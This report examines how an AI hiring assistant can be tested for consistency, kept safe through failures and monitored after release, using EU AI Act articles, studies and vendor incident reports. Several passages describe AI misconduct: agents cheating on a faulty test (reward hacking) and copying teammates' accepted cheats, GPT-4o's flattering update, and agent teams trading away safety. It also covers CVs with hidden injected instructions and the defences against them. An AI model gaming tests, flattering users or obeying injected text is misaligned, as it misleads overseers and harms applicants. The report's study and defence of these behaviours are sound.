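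Each model attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the supplier allowed it. The team also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks can fail in more ways. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

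Progress was uneven across the dimensions. Agreement between runs stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled failed tools and reordered data well, but some did noticeably worse after a simple rewording. Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some recent models.

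Developers have reason to work on consistency as well as accuracy while models still make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect. Two models can both succeed 90% of the time, even though one fails on the same identifiable tasks and the other could fail on any task. A company can route the first model's weak tasks to a person, but it can't do that with the second.

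The evidence for a gap is fairly strong on these two benchmarks, but they cover a small range of work, and the team used only one set of tools and instructions for each. Giving each dimension equal weight in the overall score is also a judgement. The study ends before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

### One CV, scored many times

Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose treating a model's answer as a distribution of possible replies. The tester runs the same request many times with the same settings, each time in a fresh session, then groups replies with the same meaning and records how often each meaning occurs. The tester then changes one detail and repeats the process.

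In one test, the model was given differently worded requests to rate the risk of a borrower whose debt payments took 40% of income. The rules in the request made this a medium risk, but under some wordings the model often answered "high". Asking it to review its calculation did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. Under another wording, the model began some replies with "high risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. All the final answers under that wording were right, so a tester who groups replies by their final answer can get a different result from one who groups them by their first.

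For the hiring assistant, the provider could score one CV 200 times, rewrite its dates from "March 2019" to "03/2019", and score it another 200 times. These results are illustrative:

| Score | Original dates | Rewritten dates |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 20% | 45% |
| 70–79 | 70% | 50% |
| 80–89 | 10% | 5% |

One of the framework's measures of change is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two columns:

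$$D_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.20-0.45| + |0.70-0.50| + |0.10-0.05|\right) = 0.25$$

A quarter of the runs in one column would have to move to another band for the two columns to match. Two batches of 200 runs on the unchanged CV would typically differ by about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The distance doesn't show whether a change is harmful. It would be the same if the rewritten dates had raised the scores by the same amount, or if the low scores had been in the 20s instead of the 60s. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore also add up the probability of undesirable outcomes, and weight them by severity where possible. If this applicant deserves at least 70, the rewritten dates raise the chance of an undesirable score from 20% to 45%. The provider could convert all dates to the original format before scoring. If that brought that chance back to 20%, the control would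 have removed $1-0.20/0.45$, or 56%, of the wrongly low scores for CVs with the second date format.

The same method can test for bias. When the user said they were American, the model's favourite album changed at two of three temperatures. That may be harmless in a music recommendation, but a similar change would need an explanation if the provider had altered only an applicant's nationality.

The main drawback is the number of requests needed. Testing ten versions of 100 CVs with 200 runs each takes 200,000 requests, ten times as many as the assistant handles in a year. Testing can still miss rare results. In one album test, increasing the runs from 50 to 300 raised the number of different answers from seven to 11. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also used only one small model, so their figures are weak evidence about other models.

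### Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

| Remedy | What it can improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Consistency from month to month | Missed improvements |
| Fixed output format | Variation in wording | The format may change the answer |
| Repeated sampling with voting | Random errors | Several times the computing cost |
| Retrieval of sources | Errors of fact | Searches can fetch the wrong document |
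| Abstention | Errors the system can anticipate | More CVs to read by hand |
| Human review | Errors a reviewer notices | Staff time |

Fixing the model version prevents unexpected changes in behaviour when a supplier releases a new one. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 150 agent tasks and reports mixed results, even though the newer version scored better on benchmarks and cost a third less per token. The provider can keep the old version only until the supplier retires it, and a fixed version's output still varies from run to run.

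A company that runs the model on its own servers can remove the variation that comes from other customers' requests. After Thinking Machines made the arithmetic independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. However, the change guarantees the same answer only when the input is exactly the same, so it would not help the applicant whose dates are in a different format.

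Fixed output formats make answers easier to compare. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, 50 runs produced 50 differently worded replies that named only five albums in total. But a format can affect the content. *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* led the rankings when the model could list several albums, but never appeared when the model had to name just one without explanation. A format that allowed only a risk category would also have cut off the self-corrections in the borrower test.

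With voting, the system runs a request several times and takes the most common answer, or the middle one if the answers are scores. Google researchers reported in 2022 that this raised one model's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. If each run puts an applicant on the correct side of the threshold 80% of the time, the majority of five independent runs does so 94% of the time. But if each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting makes the assistant more consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the second.

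Retrieval gives the model relevant documents so that it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. For example, the hiring assistant might look up an unfamiliar foreign qualification. In Handa and Azad's study, retrieval raised the average score for complete questions from 23 to 44 out of 100, but scores still fell when questions arrived in pieces. The search method that scored highest on complete questions lost the most points when they were split up. Rephrasing a question as a conversation can make the search return the wrong documents, and a model may fail to combine the right ones even when it has them.

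Abstention means giving no score when the system's confidence is low, and passing the CV to a recruiter. It works only if low confidence is a reliable sign of likely error. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence ratings predicted failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, though results on GAIA were more encouraging.

Suppose the assistant gives 200 of 20,000 applicants a wrongly low score, and the provider has recruiters read the 2,000 CVs with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to whether a score is wrong, they will find about 20 of the 200. If half the errors are in that group, they will find up to 100. The provider could also replace the model's stated confidence with a repeat test, scoring each CV five times and withholding the score when the results differ widely. This would miss errors that repeat,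 such as those caused by a PDF reader that always skips the second column.

Human review can catch those errors if the reviewer looks at the original CV and judges it independently, but people often don't. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

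Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced group.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, but awareness alone may not change much. A stronger measure is to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a judgement. At three minutes a CV, doing this for all 20,000 applications would take 1,000 hours and remove most of the reason to buy the assistant. An employer could instead hide only the scores near the threshold and a random sample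 of the rest. The provider can also measure over-reliance in a trial by showing recruiters old applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of the wrong scores they correct.

### What the provider must declare

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*) but does not name the metrics, so for now the provider has to choose and justify its own.

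Article 13, which covers the instructions in more detail, also requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, to give the system's performance for specific groups. Neither article explicitly requires providers to state how much results vary between runs. A provider could meet the wording of Article 15 by reporting a single average, but employers would learn little from it about how far to trust one score.

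In a more useful declaration, the provider might report that it scored 5,000 applications five times each, and that 1% of the scores were wrongly low. It could add that 6% of applicants, and 14% of those with career breaks, crossed the 70-point threshold between runs. An employer would then know to have a recruiter read the CV of anyone who scores close to 70.

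## How is the system kept safe when something fails?

A system that gives accurate, consistent scores can still fail if a data centre loses its connection or an applicant tampers with a file. Article 15 of the AI Act covers such failures in two paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but the paragraph does not require any particular kind.

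Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release learns from the effects of its own biased output. The hiring assistant would do this if its provider kept adjusting it to match recruiters' decisions. The provider can weaken the loop by using only judgements that recruiters recorded before they saw a score.

Paragraph 5 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, output or performance.

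### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example in the hiring assistant | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier outage or withdrawal | The model stops answering | Timeout, reading by hand, a replacement ready for use |
| Bad input | A scanned CV contains no readable text | Input check that sends the file to a recruiter |
| Hostile input | A CV contains hidden instructions | Check for invisible text, limited permissions |
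| Failing tool or data source | The database of foreign qualifications returns nothing | Timeout, and a label of "not checked" instead of "not qualified" |
| Error spreading between agents | One agent misreads a CV and others rely on its summary | Access to the original CV, checks before agents share work |

A lift can fail safely by stopping at the next floor. The hiring assistant has no equally neutral state, because a missing score can look like a low one. The safest default is to mark the score as missing and have recruiters read the CV. Input checks are not neutral either. A rule that stops any file with fewer than 100 readable words would catch most scanned pages, but it would also stop a school-leaver's very short CV.

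Limited permissions help with most of these failures because they work whatever the cause. For systems that use tools, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs), human approval, isolated environments for running software, and logs of every transaction. If the model can only read one CV and return one number, neither a hidden instruction nor a mistake can make it email applicants or delete their records.

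### One day without the model

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's service for other software companies had errors or delays between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. Functions for searching and attaching files were also affected, which would matter to any product that sends PDFs. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Services recovered at 11:16 a.m., but then the same provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted the network again.

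Suppose the hiring assistant's supplier is down for a whole working day, and an employer must draw up a shortlist from 300 applications for a vacancy by the evening. At nine o'clock the first request gets no answer. The assistant waits 30 seconds, tries twice more at longer intervals and then stops sending requests. Because of this timeout, recruiters see every new CV marked "not scored", in random order, instead of a frozen screen.

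The employer now has to either wait for the model to return or have recruiters read the CVs. At three minutes a CV, 300 applications take 15 hours, or three hours each for five recruiters. If possible, the employer should postpone the shortlist until every applicant has either a score or a human reading, so that nobody loses an interview because they applied during the outage. When the model returns, the provider sends the backlog in small batches, because the supplier's other customers will be catching up too.

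During the outage, recruiters judged 300 CVs without seeing a score, so the provider can compare their judgements with the scores the assistant produces later.

Rehearsing such a plan shows whether it works. If the provider disconnects the model for an hour with an employer's agreement, it may find that recruiters can open CVs only through the ranked list, or that newer recruiters have never seen the written criteria. US bank examiners are similarly concerned with whether a bank can continue critical work while a system is down.

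### When the supplier retires the model

A supplier gives notice before it retires a model, but the provider cannot return to the old model afterwards. Suppose the notice is 90 days. The provider first runs a replacement in the background on live applications, while recruiters still see the old model's scores. Comparing the two sets of scores shows whether a 70 still means the same thing. If the old model gave 30% of applicants at least 70 and the new one gives 45%, an employer that keeps 70 as its threshold for interviews will interview 50% more people.

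The provider's tests for bias take six weeks, which leaves 48 days for a staged release. The provider first switches a tenth of vacancies to the new model, moving whole vacancies so that candidates for the same job compete on the same scale. With 20,000 applications a year, a tenth of vacancies brings in only about 77 applications in two weeks. That is enough to reveal missing scores or a broken format, but far too few to show that wrongly low scores have doubled from 1% to 2%, so the staged release cannot replace the earlier tests.

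If something goes wrong, the provider can roll back to the old model, but only until the retirement date. After that, it has to fall back on recruiters or another model. Since a supplier may give much less than 90 days' notice, the provider needs a replacement it has already tested.

Configuration changes can also cause failures. OpenAI (2026) blamed an incompatible configuration update for two disruptions to logins and conversations on 25 July, which lasted 51 and 34 minutes. Releasing such an update in stages limits how many users it reaches, and rolling it back quickly shortens the disruption.

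### Why a second model is a weaker backup than it looks

A second supplier's model can take over when the main model is unavailable, unless the second supplier is down too. If each supplier is down for three hours a month at random times, both will be down at once for only about nine minutes a year.

Real outages may not be so independent. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, lists a Claude disruption lasting 2 hours 57 minutes. A 34-minute routing fault at OpenAI fell entirely within that period.

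Xinhua found no confirmed common cause, and outages on a single morning could be a coincidence. But competitors share infrastructure. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such arrangement. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, apologised to its "compute partners" after the September outage. Before paying for a backup, the provider should ask which data centres and network companies it depends on.

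A second model is less useful for catching wrong scores. Suppose each model gets a share $p$ of CVs wrong, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same CVs. By the definition of correlation,

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If both models are wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 0.25% of CVs. If $r$ is 0.6, they are both wrong on 3.1%, about twelve times as many.

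*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this correlation for 15 models from nine companies. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mix of general tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The table applies these averages to an error rate of 5%, which is an approximation because the models' error rates differed.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the main model's errors that the backup also gets wrong |
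|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.38 (Chen, harder test) | 2.1% | 41% |
| 0.46 (Chen, general tests) | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |

The evidence closest to the hiring assistant's case comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The researchers compared these ratings with their own and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of typical models from different companies. This is probably too high, because any mistake in the human ratings counts as an error by both models. The paper's better-known figure of 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test when both were wrong, which is not a correlation. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors,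 so better models may not solve the problem.

Buying from a different company helps only a little. In Chen's general tests, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A less similar model can also be less accurate, which cancels out part of the benefit.

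Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

There is some evidence that choosing models for differences in how they produce text reduces shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way agreed on the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly and repeating this whenever a model changes. The provider could do this with past applications that already have trustworthy scores.

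Shared errors also affect applicants who apply to several employers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates. At least nine of the ten usually preferred the competitor in 17.3% of cases, compared with 5.6% for versions of the same models before their final stages of training. Much of the increase probably reflects better agreement about qualifications, since some candidates were weaker. But the rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, even though versions of the same candidate differed only in names and age signals. A backup model may therefore reject the same older applicants as the main one.

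A recruiter who reads the original CV without seeing the score is probably a better check, though recruiters can share a model's bias against career breaks. During outages, it might be enough to use a simpler program that checks for a legally required licence and leaves everything else to a person.

### When agents work in groups

If the provider divides the assistant's work between several agents, with one extracting qualifications, another scoring them and a third checking the result, the agents can pass on each other's mistakes. Two studies from November 2026 examined how groups of agents fail.

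In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing a program to return whatever answer the faulty test expected. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

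Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the agents worked on only two problems, and all 3,055 submissions on one of them followed the rules, so the task matters too. The experiments that changed only what the record showed are stronger evidence that agents copy each other.

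Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. The timing of warnings also mattered. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before it is accepted.

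Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Claude models had a different problem in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

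Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview built software whose detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points below the single agent. Testing one agent, or even one team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

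Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams tested the complete software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the news results less well. The 84% also depends on labels from a Claude model that had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

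The most reliable remedy was both to give one agent authority to correct any part of the software for safety and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. In the hiring assistant, one agent could run complete applications through the system and have permission to correct any step, and a named employee could be responsible for the result.

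### Defending against attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. It has the same title as an earlier taxonomy (NIST, 2025) but concentrates on AI agents. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

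An applicant might hide white text in a CV to get a higher score. This attack happens during operation, and the applicant controls one document and probably knows little about the assistant. A dishonest employee of the provider, with full knowledge of the system, might instead alter the correct scores in the test data before release. A check for hidden text would not detect that change. For insiders, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend dividing sensitive duties between people and keeping audit logs.

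CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft European standard from May 2026, supports paragraph 5 of Article 15. It covers tampering with training data, tampering with ready-made models, inputs that cause mistakes, theft of confidential information, and flaws in the model itself. For each, it has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Against hidden text, they might work like this:

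1. **Prevent:** the assistant reads only text that is visible on the page.
2. **Detect:** it compares the visible text with the full contents of the file.
3. **Respond:** it withholds the score and sends the CV to a recruiter.
4. **Resolve:** the provider repairs the PDF reader and rescores earlier CVs that contained hidden text.
5. **Control:** the model has no access to other applicants' files, so a successful attack affects only one score.

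According to the draft, providers cannot eliminate every risk and may use alternative measures if they can justify them in the technical documentation. The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, so the provider needs separate protection against someone using a recruiter's stolen password.

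## What is watched after release, and what triggers a new assessment?

Some figures in the hiring assistant's risk file are little better than guesses until employers start using the assistant. For example, the estimate that recruiters reject 5% of low-scoring applicants without reading their applications comes from a small trial. Article 72 of the AI Act requires post-market monitoring throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan.

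### A monitoring plan

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST's report AI 800-4, divide monitoring into six kinds. Here they are applied to the hiring assistant, with illustrative thresholds:

| Kind of monitoring | What the provider tracks | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Wrongly low scores in a graded sample | More than 1.5% |
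| Operational | CVs that get no score | More than 2% in a day |
| Human factors | Low-scoring applicants rejected unread | More than 8% in a month |
| Security | CVs with hidden text, and their scores | Any attack that raises a score |
| Compliance | Scores for people who have not applied for a vacancy | Any confirmed case |
| Large-scale impacts | Wrongly low scores by group, across all employers | One group's rate is over twice that of other applicants |

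The 8% threshold follows from the provider's own criteria. If 1% of scores are wrongly low, an unread-rejection rate of 10% would mean 20 wrongful rejections a year, which is the limit. Acting at 8% leaves some time to fix the problem. Each threshold also needs a named person and a first step, such as calling the employers with the highest rates within a week.

For every application, the assistant logs the score, any errors, the versions of the model, instructions and PDF reader, and when the recruiter opened the CV. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard from May 2026, also counts it as an event when something expected doesn't happen, such as when a recruiter never opens the CV. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant may not suspect discrimination until a year after a rejection,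 so the six-month minimum for employers could be too short. But data protection law limits how long anyone can keep personal data.

Two experienced recruiters, neither of whom helped develop the assistant, grade a random sample of CVs each month without seeing its scores, and a third settles disagreements. The provider mixes in some CVs that the recruiters graded a year earlier. If they now grade those more strictly, an apparent fall in the assistant's accuracy may be due to the stricter grading.

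Employers report who got interviews and, a year later, how well their hires are doing. Some employers also interview a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants, as in the validity tests.

The provider can also score the same 100 CVs many times every week. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that repeated sampling needs only a model's answers, so it works even when the supplier reveals nothing else. Because the CVs stay the same, any shift in the scores comes from the model or the software rather than the applicants.

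### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Their report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure which difficulties do the most harm.

Participants' most basic complaint was that they lacked trusted guidelines. They were often unsure what to measure, what baseline to compare it with, or what to do about an anomaly. Correct answers to check a system against may arrive late, be expensive or not exist. In hiring, for example, the correct answer depends partly on how well rejected applicants would have done in the job, which can't be observed.

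Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have underexplored them. This would be a serious gap for the hiring assistant, because the number of wrongful rejections depends heavily on what recruiters do. Asking users would not easily close the gap, since one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

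Participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. A harm spread across thousands of people, such as a small bias in CV scores, may not be visible in any single case. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report leaves open who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

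### How many outputs does someone have to grade?

Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. The provider wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, the number of graded outputs it needs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475+0.0651)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

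The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 20,000 applications a year, the provider receives 2,200 in about 40 days. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on every CV, grading them takes a total of 220 hours per period.

An employer with 500 applications a year would need more than four years to collect 2,200. If it compared one half-year of 250 applications with the next, it could reliably detect only a fall in accuracy to about 88% or lower. Small employers therefore can't monitor accuracy by themselves, so the provider has to pool their data. But averaging the pooled data may hide a fault that affects only the one employer that hires nurses.

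The same problem affects groups of applicants. People with career breaks send about 2,000 of the 20,000 applications, so grading all of their applications for a year would still give slightly too few for one period.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. The provider would need about 47,000 applications in each period, or more than two years' worth, to notice that wrongful rejections had doubled from one in 2,000 applications to one in 1,000. It does better to track an earlier step, the share of low-scoring applications that are rejected unread. About 140 low-scoring applications per period are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15%, and the logs record unread rejections without any grading. For the rarest and most serious harms, the provider has to investigate individual cases.

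When the provider knows what has changed, it can also save work by testing both versions on the same CVs. If the new model corrects 1% of the old one's scores and introduces errors in another 3%, accuracy falls by the same two points, but about 780 CVs are enough to detect the drop.

Adding more measures also produces more false alarms. A plan with 20 measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, produces one false alarm a month on average.

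### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

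The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

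The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people were pleased. The hiring assistant's provider would make the same mistake if it judged the assistant's scores by how often recruiters agreed with them, since an assistant that confirmed recruiters' first impressions would do very well.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle ones. Monitoring after release worked fairly quickly in this case, probably because users could see the flattery themselves.

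### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause of a less visible problem. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models:

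| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | From 4 September, in stages |
| A wrong setting corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens | 25–26 August | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

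A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the first fault worse. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround that had been hiding it.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so the faults were harder to reproduce.

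The sample-size formula shows why misrouting is hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose a misrouted request has a 75% chance of a correct answer instead of 95%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, and detecting that drop would take about 300,000 graded outputs in each period. If 16% are misrouted, it would take about 940. But if the company logs which type of server handled each request and compares the server types directly, about 50 graded outputs from each type are enough.

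Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised to build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

### The same pattern in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them:

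- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

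The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide its bug. The third change had passed weeks of internal testing, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic now says it will run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. The promises it made in 2025 did not prevent a repeat, but they mainly concerned the servers, which worked properly this time. A company that reaches Claude through the API, as the hiring assistant's provider might, would have noticed no change. But that company also writes its own instructions, and adding a line that asks for shorter explanations could lower the quality of its scores in the same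 way.

### What triggers a new assessment

A provider can't repeat its whole risk assessment after every change, so the plan should specify which steps each event triggers.

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retires the old model | Accuracy, consistency and bias tests, residual risk |
| New tool or data | The assistant starts reading applicants' online profiles | Hazard identification, security tests |
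| New user group | A hospital starts using it to hire nurses | Validity tests on nurses' applications, instructions for use |
| New misuse | Managers enter current staff as applicants | Misuse analysis, controls |
| Incident | The PDF reader drops a page and 30 people lose interviews | Every estimate and control for that hazard |
| Near miss | A recruiter notices swapped scores just before the rejection emails go out | The same as for an incident |

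Near misses deserve as much attention as incidents because they are usually more common and often only luck kept them from becoming incidents. Employers will report them only if reporting is easy and nobody gets blamed. Summaries of real use or another company's incident can also reveal new misuse.

The supplier's repeat evaluations under the Code of Practice don't replace any of this, because they concern systemic risks. If the provider decides that a trigger does not call for a new assessment, it should record why.

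### When is a modification substantial?

An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification under Article 3(23). The system then needs a new conformity assessment, the check before release that it meets the law. An employer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

This works well for a machine that gets a new motor every ten years, but less well for language models, which are updated more often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, many of them combining smaller changes. Suppose ten updates to the hiring assistant each lower accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, taking it from 95% to 92%. No single update clearly affects compliance, and detecting a 0.3-point drop would take about 85,000 graded outputs in each period. The provider can catch the overall decline by comparing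 every new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous one.

The provider may also not know that anything has changed. If the supplier adjusts its servers, as Anthropic did in August 2025, the model's name and version can stay the same while its answers get worse.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the maker uses this plan to describe the changes it expects to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

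The AI Act allows something similar, because a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider has documented the changes in advance. A plan for the hiring assistant might allow a newer model from the same supplier if it passes the existing test on 5,000 applications and no group gets wrongly low scores at more than twice the rate of others. It would not allow the assistant to start scoring a new occupation or choosing whom to dismiss.

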